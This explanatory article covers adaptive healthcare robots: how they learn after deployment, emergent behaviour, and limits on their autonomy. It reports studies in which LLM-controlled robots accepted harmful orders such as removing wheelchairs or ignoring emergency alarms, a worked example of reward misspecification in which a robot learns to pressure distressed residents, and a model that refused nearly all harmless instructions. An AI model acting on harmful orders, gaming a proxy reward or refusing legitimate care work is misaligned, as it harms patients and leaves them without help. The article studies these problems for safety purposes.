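# Monitoring what adaptive care robots learn to do, and limiting their autonomy in health care

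## Adaptive assistive robots and how they learn

An adaptive assistive robot helps patients or people in need of care, and its behaviour changes after it enters use, either because it learns from the people it serves or because someone installs a new model on it. Hospitals, care homes and families use assistive robots to remind, entertain, feed, guide and physically support people. Many of these robots run fixed programs, so a care home that tests one in March can expect the same behaviour in October, but it cannot expect this of an adaptive robot. In *On Healthcare Robots*, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021) note that safety law addresses the risks present when a device enters the market, although a device that learns may work quite differently later on.

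### Kinds of assistive robot

Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch sort healthcare robots into surgical, assistive and service robots. They divide assistive robots into socially assistive robots, which help through conversation, company and prompting, and physically assistive robots, which support or move the body.

The best-known social companion robots sit on a table. ElliQ, for example, is a swivelling device for older adults that starts conversations on its own and gives reminders. Telepresence and ward robots move around a building. Digital Journal's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026) describes a 1.2-metre-tall robot in an Italian hospital that can fetch water for patients, show them the way to their treatment or stand in for an absent doctor.

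Feeding aids bring food to the mouth of a person who cannot use their arms, and lifting aids move a person between bed and chair. Obi, a feeding robot, is already on the market, but *WAFFLE* (2025), a paper on when a robot should offer the next bite, notes that few people have adopted such machines, partly because the robots still have trouble picking up food and timing its delivery. Exoskeletons and walking aids act directly on the user's body. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo, 2027) discusses examples including soft exosuits for people relearning to walk after a stroke and a robotic cane that senses the user's motion and responds with vibration and light. An exosuit that adapts badly can push a leg the wrong way, a more physical error than a companion robot saying the wrong thing.

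Some robots don't fit neatly into any of these groups. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes Stretch 4, a wheeled robot that a University of New Hampshire laboratory is piloting in a flat in Durham. Several times a day it asks Brian Marquis, who is 59 and has dementia, whether he wants to exercise. If he says yes, its screen plays a workout video. It also reminds him to eat lunch and drink water.

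### What can change after delivery

The smallest change is a new value for a number that the designers left open. In *WAFFLE*, a model uses data from wearable sensors to estimate whether the moment is right for another bite, and the user sets the threshold at which that estimate becomes a command to proceed. Changing the threshold makes the same robot, with the same model, offer bites more or less readily. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, call this customisation: the user sets the value, and it stays the same until the user changes it again. They distinguish it from adaptation, in which the robot reacts to the moment without needing a lasting model of the person, for example by turning to face whoever is speaking, and from personalisation, in which the robot works from a model of the individual. With customisation, at least the user knows that something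 changed, whereas adaptation and personalisation may change the robot's behaviour without anyone knowing.

At the next level of adaptation, a robot draws on a user profile. *An Edge–Host–Cloud Architecture* (Zhao, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to talk with people with dementia about their past. Relatives and caregivers add life stories and photographs to the profile through a web portal. During the conversation, the profile is used by a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to compose replies, and a related model that interprets images. Editing the profile changes what the robot says without changing its code.

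The software can also fill in the profile itself. *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025) tested a feeding system with 60 people in an online simulation. Over successive meals, the system got better at predicting their answers on matters such as how much the robot should talk and what signal means "ready". FEAST, a feeding robot that *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes, can change more than the profile. Its user states a wish in speech or text, and a language model rewrites the robot's behaviour tree, the branching plan that sets which action follows which.

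Besides the profile, a robot can learn a policy, the rule it uses to pick its next action. People can teach it a policy by showing it what to do. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), nurses, therapists, relatives and other care providers taught tasks to a pair of robot arms over multiple visits to a test home, and on the last visit they invented their own tasks. A robot can also learn a policy from rewards, as explained below.

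A robot changes most when its model is replaced. Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot*, studied a robot in a hospital geriatric unit in two waves, before and after such a change. Replacing a vision-language-action model can also affect how a robot moves, because this single neural network turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Grip, speed and route may all shift together, including in tasks nobody meant to change.

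The new model does not have to run on the robot. *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (Kian, Ignatova and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a web application can use outside language models and switch supplier without any change to the robot's controls. A care home's robot could then start talking differently from one day to the next, even though its body and control software had not changed.

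### Reward, policy and exploration

A reward is a number that the robot's software receives after an action, as a proxy for success. The software adjusts its policy to collect more reward. To find out which actions bring higher rewards, it must sometimes try one that does not currently look best, which engineers call exploration.

Suppose a nursing home owns a robot much like the one in Durham. Each morning it visits 30 residents and reminds them to exercise. It can give a plain reminder, add music, or mention a relative who would be pleased. The reward is 1 if the resident starts exercising within ten minutes and 0 if not. Over the first three days the robot uses each style 30 times. The plain reminder works 12 times, adding music works 15 times, and mentioning a relative works 18 times. From the fourth day on, its policy is to use the most successful style on 27 of the 30 visits and choose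 one at random on the other three. It therefore averages 28 reminders a day that mention a relative, one with music and one plain. If the success rates hold, the number of residents who exercise rises from 15 a day to nearly 18.

Nobody at the home decided that residents should hear about their relatives every morning. The evidence for the choice is also weak. With 30 trials per style, each success rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so mentioning a relative could easily have beaten music, 60 per cent to 50, by chance. The reward also doesn't measure whether residents mind, which is one way a robot can learn unwanted behaviour.

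Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, copes better with thin evidence. For each option the software keeps two counts, $\alpha$ for successes and $\beta$ for failures, both starting at 1. After an attempt with reward $r$ (1 or 0) it updates them:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + r, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + (1 - r)$$

Before the next attempt, it draws a random number for each option from the Beta distribution with those counts and uses the option with the highest number. Each distribution is a curve showing which success rates are still plausible. An option with few trials has a wide curve, so it still gets the highest number now and then. In the nursing home, after the third day, the number drawn for music would be higher than the one for the relative about one time in five.

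Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, ran this method on a small talking robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days and more than 1,400 encounters. The experiment isolates the effect of the reward unusually well, although it took place outside health care. The robot had six speaking styles, combining slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed content. One run rewarded a satisfaction score of at least 6 out of 7, another a conversation that ended in thanks or a goodbye, and another a conversation of at least two exchanges. Fast, detailed speech succeeded in 70 of 117 encounters when the reward was for at least two exchanges, the best rate of any style in that run. When the reward was for ending in thanks or a goodbye, it succeeded in none of eight encounters, and the software almost stopped using it.

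Differences between visitors may explain some of that gap, since the runs took place on different floors and days. Eight attempts are also very few, but these systems stop trying an option once it looks bad, so they stop collecting evidence that might show it is better than it looked. The robot also learned with human help. For two of the three rewards, researchers watched the camera feed and voted on each encounter as it ended.

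### One robot, a fleet, or the manufacturer

The nursing-home robot learns independently of other robots. An identical robot in another home, with other residents, may settle on playing music, and after a month the two robots' policies may have little in common. The manufacturer (the firm that places the robot on the market) may not have a copy of either policy.

In fleet learning, robots send their records to a common server, which trains one model on all the records and returns it to every machine. Zhao and colleagues built much of the infrastructure for this. In their system, a computer near the robot runs the conversation, while a cloud service stores the profiles and gathers data that can later be used for fine-tuning (training the model further). Pooling solves the problem of having too little data, because records accumulate quickly across many robots. But a style of reminder that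 works with the residents of one home can also spread to another where nobody ever responded to it, and the shared model tends to adopt whatever works for the average resident.

A manufacturer updates the model in its own laboratory, tests it there and sends the same version to every customer. Such an update has a date and can have a version number, unlike the gradual learning of a single robot. This creates a practical problem for the deployer (the hospital, care home or service that uses the robot), because one robot can change in all these ways at once. For example, the manufacturer may install a new language model in the same week that the robot's local policy drifts towards another kind of reminder.

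### A robot that personalised itself at home

Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism*, left a reward-learning robot in private homes for over a month. Their tabletop robot, Kiwi, went to 17 autistic children aged three to seven and stayed for 41 days on average. Kiwi posed as a space explorer in need of help, and a tablet offered ten kinds of early maths game at five levels of difficulty. After each game the software computed a reward from the level $c$ and the number of mistakes $m$:

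$$R = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } m \le 5 \\ -c & \text{if } m > 5 \end{cases}$$

The software earned 4 points for a game at level 4 with two mistakes and lost 5 for a game at level 5 with six mistakes, so it did best by making games as hard as the child could manage. It used Q-learning, which keeps a table with a running estimate of future reward for each pairing of situation and action. With ten games and five levels, the table had only 50 cells, but the difficulty began to settle only after more than 100 games, or about ten sessions. A second learner, which chose how much help to give after a mistake, settled within 25 to 50 mistakes and requests for help.

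The seven children with usable video were engaged for 65 per cent of the time on average, with no decline over the weeks. Children whose suitable level was low were less engaged. Clabaugh and colleagues suspect that the learning process was the cause, because these children sat through many games that were too hard while the software was still exploring to find their level.

All 16 children who took the maths tests before and after improved, by about seven points on each of two subtests. This is poor evidence that the adaptation helped, because the study had no control group, every child was also in full-time education and therapy, and scores rose whether or not the software had settled on a level. The evidence for adaptation is no stronger elsewhere. *A Multimodal Adaptive Framework for Social Interaction with the MiRo-E Robot* summarises work by Donnermann and colleagues, who could not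 establish that an adaptive robot worked better than a fixed one with university students.

The 2026 successors each keep only part of this design. Kian and colleagues, from the same university group, returned to homes for six weeks with a robot that guides anxious students through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. They had 103 participants in the laboratory but only four at home, and they tested the architecture and its usability, not a policy learned from rewards. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026) adds the comparison that Clabaugh and colleagues lacked, in an eight-week trial that randomly assigned autistic children to keep a consumer robot or give it up. However, the trial tests the effect of access to a robot, not whether learning improves the robot.

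Other home studies are short. In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) gave nine people with dementia a therapy robot for a week, and they completed nearly half of the scheduled sessions. In *ELLA* (2026), a storytelling robot spent eight days with ten children, and researchers had read every generated story beforehand. Two users had FEAST at home for five days. Kiwi needed ten sessions to begin settling on a level, so a week is hardly long enough to see what a robot will learn to do.

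### How far deployment has come

Ragusa and colleagues give the best recent count of AI systems that monitor or assist patients remotely, in a review for the 2027 volume of the *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems*. They searched three databases for papers from 2018 onwards and included 93 systems. They gave each system one grade for its autonomy and another for how close it is to routine use.

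| Grade | Action | Grade | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Senses, predicts or passes on data, without decision support | M0 | Concept or design only |
| A1 | Analyses, alerts or recommends; people keep authority over care | M1 | Prototype, simulation or laboratory test |
| A2 | Proposes, prepares or triggers an action under human authorisation or supervision | M2 | Pilot, or evaluation with real users |
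| A3 | Acts without immediate human confirmation, within set rules | M3 | Sustained deployment or routine use |

Of the 93 systems, 67 are at A1 and only 22 are at A2 or A3. Only 16 systems are robots with a physical body, but 9 of them reach A2 or A3, compared with 13 of the 77 systems without a body. None of the 16 robots has reached M3. Three of the robots at A2 reached a pilot or a test with real users: a social robot on hospital rounds, a telepresence robot and a humanoid for children with diabetes. The three robots at A3 did not get past the prototype stage.

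The absence of robots at M3 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only four systems of any kind reached M3, and if having a physical body made no difference, chance would still leave robots out of those four nearly half the time. Ragusa and colleagues warn that the number is too small for statistical conclusions. The A grades also measure authority to act, not learning, so a robot that follows rigid rules can be graded higher (A3) than one that learns fast (A1). The nursing-home robot would probably count as A3, because the review treats prompting a person as an action and nobody approves each reminder. In routine use, it would be graded both A3 and M3, a combination that no system in the review has.

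A similar robot, ElliQ, is nevertheless on sale. It starts conversations, adapts its reminders to its owner's habits and has reached both private buyers and public programmes. Ragusa and colleagues treat it as a boundary case outside their finding because its maker sells it as a consumer device for companionship and wellness, not to detect, diagnose or treat anything. Users may share a weekly report with their clinicians, but ElliQ itself makes no medical judgements. A companion robot can therefore be used in thousands of homes without being part of the monitored care that the review covers.

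The same limit applies to other robots. Ragusa and colleagues excluded surgical robotics and included other robots only if they were part of a larger system that linked sensors and inference to monitoring, decisions or action. They caution against extending the result to healthcare robots in general. A feeding arm in a private kitchen or an exoskeleton in a rehabilitation clinic could be in daily use and still not appear among the 93.

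## Emergent behaviour and how it differs from a fault

Emergent behaviour is a pattern of behaviour that nobody specified and that arises from interactions between the learning system, its users and its surroundings. It can occur even when every part of a robot works as its makers intended, so a technician who looks for broken parts will not find it.

The term "emergence" comes from the study of complex systems. Avila Negri (2021), in *Robot as Legal Person*, gives the example of a flock of birds, which takes shape without central command as each bird reacts to the others. He follows the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who prefers "emergence" to "autonomy" when writing about robots because "autonomy" invites comparisons with human beings.

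The definition requires a pattern, so one odd remark is not enough. The pattern must also be one that nobody specified, even if somebody expected it. Avila Negri points out that surprise depends on who is watching, and an experienced nurse may foresee what an engineer does not. Whether somebody specified a behaviour is easier to establish, because people can check the requirements, the program, the settings and the approval documents. The pattern must also depend on the people and the place, so the same robot might have behaved differently in another home.

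### How the nursing-home robot learns to insist

Suppose the nursing-home robot now chooses between two reminders. In the gentle one, it invites the resident to exercise and accepts the answer. In the insistent one, it repeats the request and stays beside the resident's chair. The reward is 1 if the resident gets up and 0 if not. Gentle reminders get the resident up 50 per cent of the time and cause distress 4 per cent of the time. For insistent reminders, the figures are 65 and 20 per cent. The software receives no signal about distress.

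At first the robot uses both equally. Once it has learned which earns more, it uses that reminder except when it explores, again on 10 per cent of visits. Half of those random picks are insistent too, so the insistent share settles at 95 per cent. The new averages are:

$$\text{success} = 0.95 \times 65\% + 0.05 \times 50\% = 64.25\%$$

$$\text{distress} = 0.95 \times 20\% + 0.05 \times 4\% = 19.2\%$$

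| | Even split | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of insistent reminders | 50% | 95% |
| Reminders after which the resident gets up | 57.5% | 64.25% |
| Reminders that cause distress | 12% | 19.2% |
| Residents who get up, of 30 a day | 17.3 | 19.3 |
| Distressed residents, of 30 a day | 3.6 | 5.8 |

Two more residents get up each day, but two more also become distressed. A manager who sees only the success rate will conclude that the robot has improved. The averages also don't show which residents are distressed. If the distress is spread evenly, each resident is upset about every fifth morning, but if the same six residents account for nearly all of it, they are upset almost every morning.

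Engineers call this reward misspecification: the reward omits or misstates something that people care about, so the software can earn more while serving its purpose worse. The obvious repair is to subtract a penalty $w$ for each distressed resident. The gentle reminder then earns more on average if

$$0.50 - 0.04w > 0.65 - 0.20w, \quad \text{that is, if } w > 0.94$$

Somebody therefore has to decide that distressing one resident cancels out nearly all the benefit of getting another to stand up. That is a judgement about care, which data on success rates cannot settle. The robot also needs to be able to detect distress. If its sensors detect only half the cases, the penalty must exceed 1.88 to have the same effect. The cases it misses will probably include residents who go quiet when they are upset.

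The manufacturer supplied the insistent reminder and the reward, but it did not specify how often the robot would insist. The 95 per cent came from how these residents reacted. In a home where insistence worked 45 per cent of the time, the same software would have led the robot to give gentle reminders 95 per cent of the time. If the manufacturer had simulated the outcome and approved it, the behaviour would no longer be emergent, but the residents would be just as distressed. "Emergent" therefore describes a behaviour's origin, and people still have to judge separately whether the behaviour is acceptable.

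### Malfunction, misuse, chance and drift

Several other things can make a robot behave in a way that staff do not expect.

| Term | Meaning | Example in the nursing home |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A part or program departs from its specification | The microphone fails, so the robot repeats a reminder that the resident has already answered |
| Misuse | A person uses the robot outside its intended purpose | A visitor orders the robot to block a resident's way out |
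| Random variation | Single actions differ although the policy stays the same | The robot gives three gentle reminders on Monday and none on Tuesday |
| Intended personalisation | The robot adapts in a way, and within a range, that somebody specified | The robot speaks louder to a resident with poor hearing, as its settings provide |
| Drift | The robot's behaviour or conditions move away from those at approval | Ten people with advanced dementia move in |
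| Emergent behaviour | A pattern that nobody specified arises from the interaction of system, users and surroundings | Insistent reminders rise to 95 per cent |

Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch mention the danger of surgical robots losing power in the middle of an operation, a malfunction that a technician can trace to a part or a program and fix. Resetting the nursing-home robot, by contrast, would stop it from insisting only briefly. After about six days of using both reminders equally, it would have tried each some 90 times, enough to distinguish a true gap of 15 percentage points from chance. It would then start insisting again.

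People tend to underestimate how much a robot's behaviour can vary by chance. If its policy is fixed so that, on average, 95 per cent of its reminders are insistent, the robot will give no gentle reminders on about one day in five, and three or more on about one day in five. A nurse who compares one day of each kind might wrongly conclude that the robot had changed.

Drift is any departure from the approved state, whatever the cause, so it overlaps with emergent behaviour. A worn motor, a new group of residents, a software update or a learned habit can cause it. The robot's insistence is both emergent behaviour and drift. If the manufacturer had let the robot learn in a trial home and then obtained approval for the insistent version, the behaviour would be emergent but not drift.

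### Three hard cases

A robot that plans its own rounds and earns reward for conversation will probably visit talkative residents more often. Quiet residents then get fewer visits, and so fewer chances to show that they would talk on a better day. If nobody decided that shy people should have less company, the pattern is emergent. If the home's contract also promises every resident a daily visit and the robot misses some, it breaks its specification, and the home can complain of a defect even though the learning software ran exactly as written. Because a pattern can be both emergent and a breach of a requirement, asking whether it is a bug is often a poor way to start.

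A robot that stops asking a resident who always refuses is harder to classify. If the designers wrote a rule to stop after 20 refusals, this is intended personalisation. If the software learned to stop because visiting somebody else brought a higher reward, the behaviour is emergent, though many people would still welcome it as respect for the resident's wishes. Emergent behaviour can therefore be good, but it can also rest on little evidence. A resident who would say yes on 14 per cent of mornings, about once a week, has a one in twenty chance of refusing 20 times in a row. The resident may also have refused because of a pain that has since gone, and a robot that no longer asks will not detect the change.

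When a new language model changes the robot's tone overnight, the manufacturer has chosen the model, but perhaps nobody chose the tone. The change meets the requirement that nobody specified it, but not the requirement that it arise from interaction, since the new tone would appear on the first morning in any home. It is best to call this drift caused by an update. If residents give shorter replies to the brisker voice, and the robot learns from those replies to cut its conversations short, that learned pattern is emergent. The distinction matters in practice because reinstalling the old model restores the old tone but may leave the learned habit in place.

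### Deterministic and cognitive robots

In *COMEST ziņojums par robotikas ētiku* (2017), the Latvian edition of its advice on robots, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology (COMEST) distinguishes deterministic robots from cognitive ones. A deterministic robot's program fixes its behaviour in advance, even if the robot is very complex and works with little or no human supervision. A cognitive robot learns from experience and adjusts its own algorithms, so people can predict its decisions only statistically. COMEST warns that a cognitive robot's behaviour may be catastrophic outside the environment in which it learned. The commission would regulate deterministic robots mainly by law and add codes of practice and ethical guidelines for cognitive ones, partly because it is less clear who is responsible for what cognitive robots do.

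This distinction usefully separates learning from independence. A hospital delivery cart that follows a fixed program all night without supervision is deterministic, while the reminder robot is cognitive although it decides very little. The boundary between the two classes is not sharp, however. People can predict the reminder robot only statistically, but they can do so very well. Anyone who knew the four percentages could have forecast its effect on the residents before delivery, but the home lacked a measurement of distress. A language model that no longer learns and always picks the most likely next word is close to deterministic, yet nobody can list in advance what it will reply to 30 residents. One robot can also belong to both classes, with a fixed program driving the wheels and a learned policy choosing the words, so it makes more sense to classify each function than the whole robot.

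CERNA, a French commission on research ethics in digital science, wrote *Éthique de la recherche en robotique* (2014) for the people who design robots. It sought to make ethical thinking part of research and declined to set new ethical norms, which it expected to go out of date quickly. Grinbaum, Chatila and colleagues (2017) summarise its recommendations in English. These cover autonomous robots in general, but several apply directly to robots that learn.

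CERNA wants researchers to analyse how predictable the robot and its human partner are as one system. They should include uncertainty in what the robot perceives and does, possible failures by either side, and every state the system can reach. This is manageable for the reminder robot. Its learning can settle on 95 per cent gentle or 95 per cent insistent reminders, so the designers could have tested both with residents and counted how often each caused distress. But a robot that composes its own sentences has too many reachable states to list in practice.

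Another recommendation is to check whether the software can tell apparently similar situations apart, especially when a decision depends only on that distinction. The reminder robot cannot, because it receives the same reward whether a resident stands up willingly or stands up to get away from it. CERNA also insists that an operator must never be mistaken about which state the robot is in. A nurse who watched the robot in its first week and still thinks it is gentle half the time is mistaken in this way.

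Grinbaum and colleagues require the human-robot system to be predictable however complex it is, but they also concede that nobody can fully understand an autonomous robot's behaviour. These positions are compatible if prediction means knowing what range of things a robot may come to do, and how often, rather than forecasting each act. Avila Negri similarly argues that people can foresee the main risks of a particular use of a surgical robot even if they cannot foresee everything.

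### Does unpredictability make a robot autonomous?

Avila Negri argues against giving robots legal personhood, as the European Parliament suggested in 2017. Supporters reason that robots now do things nobody anticipated, so they are autonomous and the law should recognise this. He replies that they confuse autonomy with unpredictable results, which machines under direct human control also produce. This objection applies to much writing on learning robots. He adds that "autonomy" may mean consciousness, the ability to work without supervision or the ability to learn, and that a robot may have one of these without the others.

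Avila Negri is right that surprise is no evidence of autonomy. Suppose a nurse steers a telepresence robot into a bedroom at dusk, and the resident mistakes the voice from the screen for her late husband's. Nobody foresaw this, but the robot decided nothing. A definition of emergent behaviour that relied on surprise would wrongly include the telepresence robot. The reminder robot, by contrast, acts all day without anyone's immediate approval, even though its long-run behaviour is easy to calculate.

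Despite this objection, learning still makes a difference. Suppose the same situation arises in the home a month later. The telepresence robot still turns left when the nurse pushes the stick left. The surprise came from the resident, and the nurse can learn from it and announce herself next time. The reminder robot, with the same resident at the same hour, now insists 95 per cent of the time instead of 50. Its own rule has changed, so tests from the first week no longer show how it behaves. A nurse's habits can change as well, but her colleagues can ask her about them.

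### Experiments with language models

Language models widen the range of things a robot may do that nobody specified, because people can ask for anything in their own words. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) examined two sides of this problem in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*.

To look for discrimination, they gave two models unfinished sentences about a robot's next action and calculated the probability each model assigned to each possible ending. One sentence described the face a robot would show on seeing a certain person. GPT-3.5 rated sadness most likely for blind and paralysed people, and happiness or surprise for most others. When the sentence was about whom to ask for help with cooking dinner, it nearly always rated a non-disabled person as more likely than a disabled person, whatever the disability. No designer would write a rule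 that a care robot should look sad whenever it meets a blind resident. Like the overnight change of tone, this behaviour comes with the model, and the robot doesn't have to learn it in the home.

To test safety, they gave four chatbots from December 2023 a list of tasks for an imagined robot and asked whether each was acceptable and feasible. Of the 31 harmful tasks, HuggingChat, which ran Llama 2, rated 10 acceptable, ChatGPT 8, Gemini 3 and Microsoft's CoPilot 1. The only harmful task that all four accepted was taking away people's mobility aids, such as wheelchairs, without permission. The ratings depended heavily on wording. All four rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

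Azeem and colleagues count a system as unsafe after a single failure, much as engineers would ground an aircraft if a critical part failed in an early test. All four chatbots failed by that standard. The standard is suitable for deciding whether to release a robot, but it is of little use for estimating how often a robot would cause harm. The team ran the safety prompts only once under each condition, used no physical robot, and had the models rate tasks rather than carry them out. The models are also three years old.

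Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested much newer models in a setting closer to care. They simulated a patient room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment. Each of 72 models could control a robot through 11 skills, such as moving to a place or picking up an object. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, 30 in each of nine categories, for example, to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medicine. They then used another language model, GPT-5.4, to judge whether each response broke the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

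On average, the models broke them in 54.4 per cent of cases, with a range of 6.3 to 98.1 per cent. The median was 23.7 per cent for proprietary models and 72.8 per cent for open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The difference matters in health care because a hospital may have to run a model on its own computers to meet privacy rules, which in practice means using an open-weight one. Models refused orders to steal or cause obvious destruction more reliably than orders to delay an emergency response or adjust a device, which can sound like ordinary clinical commands.

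A model could score well by refusing everything, so Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote every instruction in a harmless form. The models refused 11.9 per cent of these on average. Across all 72 models, refusing harmless instructions was not significantly linked to refusing harmful ones, so the safest models were not simply refusing more of everything. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, versions with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless instructions.

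Two further results suggest that updating a robot may not make it safer. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 models trained further on medical material with the general models they were based on. The violation rate fell in only seven of the 14 pairs, so a manufacturer that installs a "medical" version cannot assume that it is safer. They also took the 17 models with violation rates above 80 per cent and added a reminder to their instructions to behave responsibly. This reduced the average violation rate only from 90.1 to 84.6 per cent. With the reminder, one small medical model, MedGemma 4B, went from refusing 7.0 per cent of harmless instructions to refusing 96.3 per cent, which made it useless as an attendant.

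These rates do not translate directly into risks on a ward. Nearly all the models ran without extended reasoning, and a single language model judged the results, with researchers checking only 45 of its verdicts by hand. The newest models tested date from April 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones. Newer models in the experiment tended to have lower violation rates, so today's best models may well have lower rates still.

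Progress on one kind of safety may not carry over to another. *Before We Trust Them* (2026) tested models on navigation and emergency scenarios and found that some newer models behaved no more safely than older ones given the same prompt. The models did well when the layout was explicit and the constraints were easy to satisfy, but worse when they had to fill in missing information or put safety ahead of a competing goal. A care robot needs to refuse plainly harmful orders and also to notice danger in legitimate tasks, which is a different skill.

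By the definition above, Nakao and Takemoto mostly measured responses to misuse, in which somebody gives a harmful order and the model plans to carry it out. Each instruction started a new session, so no model could pick up habits from the patients. The nine categories also left out psychological manipulation of vulnerable patients, which the researchers suggest adding. The test would probably have missed the reminder robot's insistence.

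The evidence on robots that learn from people outside the laboratory shows much milder harm. While it was learning, Clabaugh and colleagues' robot gave some children maths games that were too hard. This was a real burden but far from an injury, and it happened in family homes rather than hospitals or care homes.

Experiments without patients cannot show whether learned behaviour has already harmed someone in care. Showing that would require incident records that link an injury or a patient's distress to the policy the robot was following at the time. The nursing home in the example would have trouble supplying such records, because its staff would see about two more upset residents a day but no fault in the robot.

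## Limits on a robot's autonomy and how they are enforced

A nursing home can restrict what a robot may do even when the robot has no fault to repair. A restriction reduces robot autonomy, the range of actions a robot may take without a person's immediate approval. Its effect on the patient's self-determination, the right and ability to make one's own decisions, depends on the case. Many writers on care use "autonomy" for both, which makes it easy to assume that restricting a robot always protects the patient.

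*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) describes a rule under which a care robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. In that case the robot leaves them closed and explains why, but if the user is highly distressed, it opens them anyway. The restriction helps a man with dementia who has forgotten that he is undressed, but it harms a woman who knows that she is undressed, lives opposite an empty field and wants daylight. If she cannot reach the curtains herself, the robot's refusal denies her a choice that people who can walk make without asking anyone.

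Limiting a robot's autonomy can restrict or protect the self-determination of the person it cares for. Tamir (2025), in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, notes that care robots may let older people stay in their own homes longer. A ban on robots acting alone at night could therefore push somebody into residential care against their wishes. But Tamir also warns that a humanlike robot can lead people to believe that it returns their affection, and so to make choices based on false information. Forbidding the robot to profess affection would then protect their self-determination.

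### Levels of autonomy for medical robots

A single number usually describes how much a medical robot may do alone. *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed six levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | A remote-controlled surgical robot |
| 1: Robot assistance | A person keeps continuous control while the robot guides or supports | A leg device that helps with balance |
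| 2: Task autonomy | A person starts a task, the robot performs it, and the person watches | A robot that sews a seam where the surgeon has indicated |
| 3: Conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies, and a person selects or approves one | A powered artificial leg that senses the wearer's wish to move |
| 4: High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | A robotic trainee surgeon |
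| 5: Full autonomy | The robot works without any human | A robotic surgeon, which in 2017 was science fiction |

Later papers kept the level numbers but changed their definitions. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, applied a revised scale to every surgical robot that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared from 2015 to 2023. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports that 86 per cent of these robots were at level 1 and 6 per cent at level 3. According to its summary, a level 3 robot on the revised scale performs whole tasks while a surgeon oversees it and can step in, whereas at level 3 of Yang and colleagues' scale a person chooses or approves the strategy. For dental implants, *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* divides level 2 into semi-active robots, which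 drill after the surgeon has positioned the arm, and active robots, which also move to the site by themselves.

Other scales cover robots outside surgery. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) lists a ten-step scale by Beer and colleagues that runs from manual control to full automation. *From Screens to Scenes* (2025) puts a companion robot at level 2 if it recognises gestures and adapts its behaviour, and at level 3 if it assesses a person's health to personalise support.

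The nursing-home robot would be at level 2 on that last scale. It has no obvious place on the scale of Yang and colleagues. It acts without anyone's approval, which level 3 does not allow, but unlike a level 4 robot, it makes no medical decisions. Yang and colleagues warn that the same level can pose very different technical and regulatory problems in a home robot and a surgical one.

A technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission avoids part of the problem by describing autonomy in terms of four functions, which *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists as generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring. The manufacturer of the nursing-home robot generated the two kinds of reminder, the robot selects and executes them, and nobody monitors distress. If a language model composed the reminders, the robot would also generate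 the options. That would be a large change, but the robot's level of autonomy could stay the same. The four functions don't show whether the robot changes how it selects reminders over time, which matters most for a robot that learns.

### What a limit can restrict, and what it costs

Limits on a robot fall into six groups, and each makes the robot less useful in its own way.

| Limit on | Example in the nursing home | Cost |
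|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The robot may remind and play music but not hand out medicines | A resident who wants her tablets waits for a nurse |
| Space | It may not enter bedrooms | Residents who stay in bed get no reminders |
| Speed and force | It moves slowly and never touches anyone | Rounds take longer, and it cannot steady a resident who stumbles |
| Authority | A nurse approves each insistent reminder | Nurses may face up to 30 requests a morning |
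| People served | It approaches only residents who have agreed | Residents who cannot consent may go without help |
| Learning | Its policy stays fixed, or changes only within bounds or after review | It improves less, later or not at all |

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, combine several of these limits in a proposal from the company Wybe Labs. Under their proposal, each permission covers one robot, one type of task and one site, so a robot permitted to carry meals in one care home is not automatically permitted to do so in another. They also insist that a robot does not have permission to do something just because it can. If a resident says "Give me my insulin", the robot should decline politely, call a nurse and record the request, even if it could fetch the insulin.

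Their proposal restricts robots more as contact with the body becomes closer. A robot may give physical assistance only under live supervision, and in clinical procedures it is at most an instrument in a professional's hands. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) shows a drawback of such a limit. People in elder care were asked about a robot that would accompany residents to therapy, and one pointed out that residents often stop on the way and say "I feel dizzy". The robot must then be able to support them, which it cannot do if it may not touch anyone. A scale of physical contact would also rate the reminder robot as fairly safe because it only talks, but a robot that never touches anyone may still do harm.

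A robot can be given more authority as it gains experience. In Eide and Holt's example for a care home, a robot may work with less supervision after at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. A robot whose true intervention rate is four times that limit would still pass by chance about 9 per cent of the time after 400 hours. Eide and Holt present these thresholds as proposals that have not been tested empirically.

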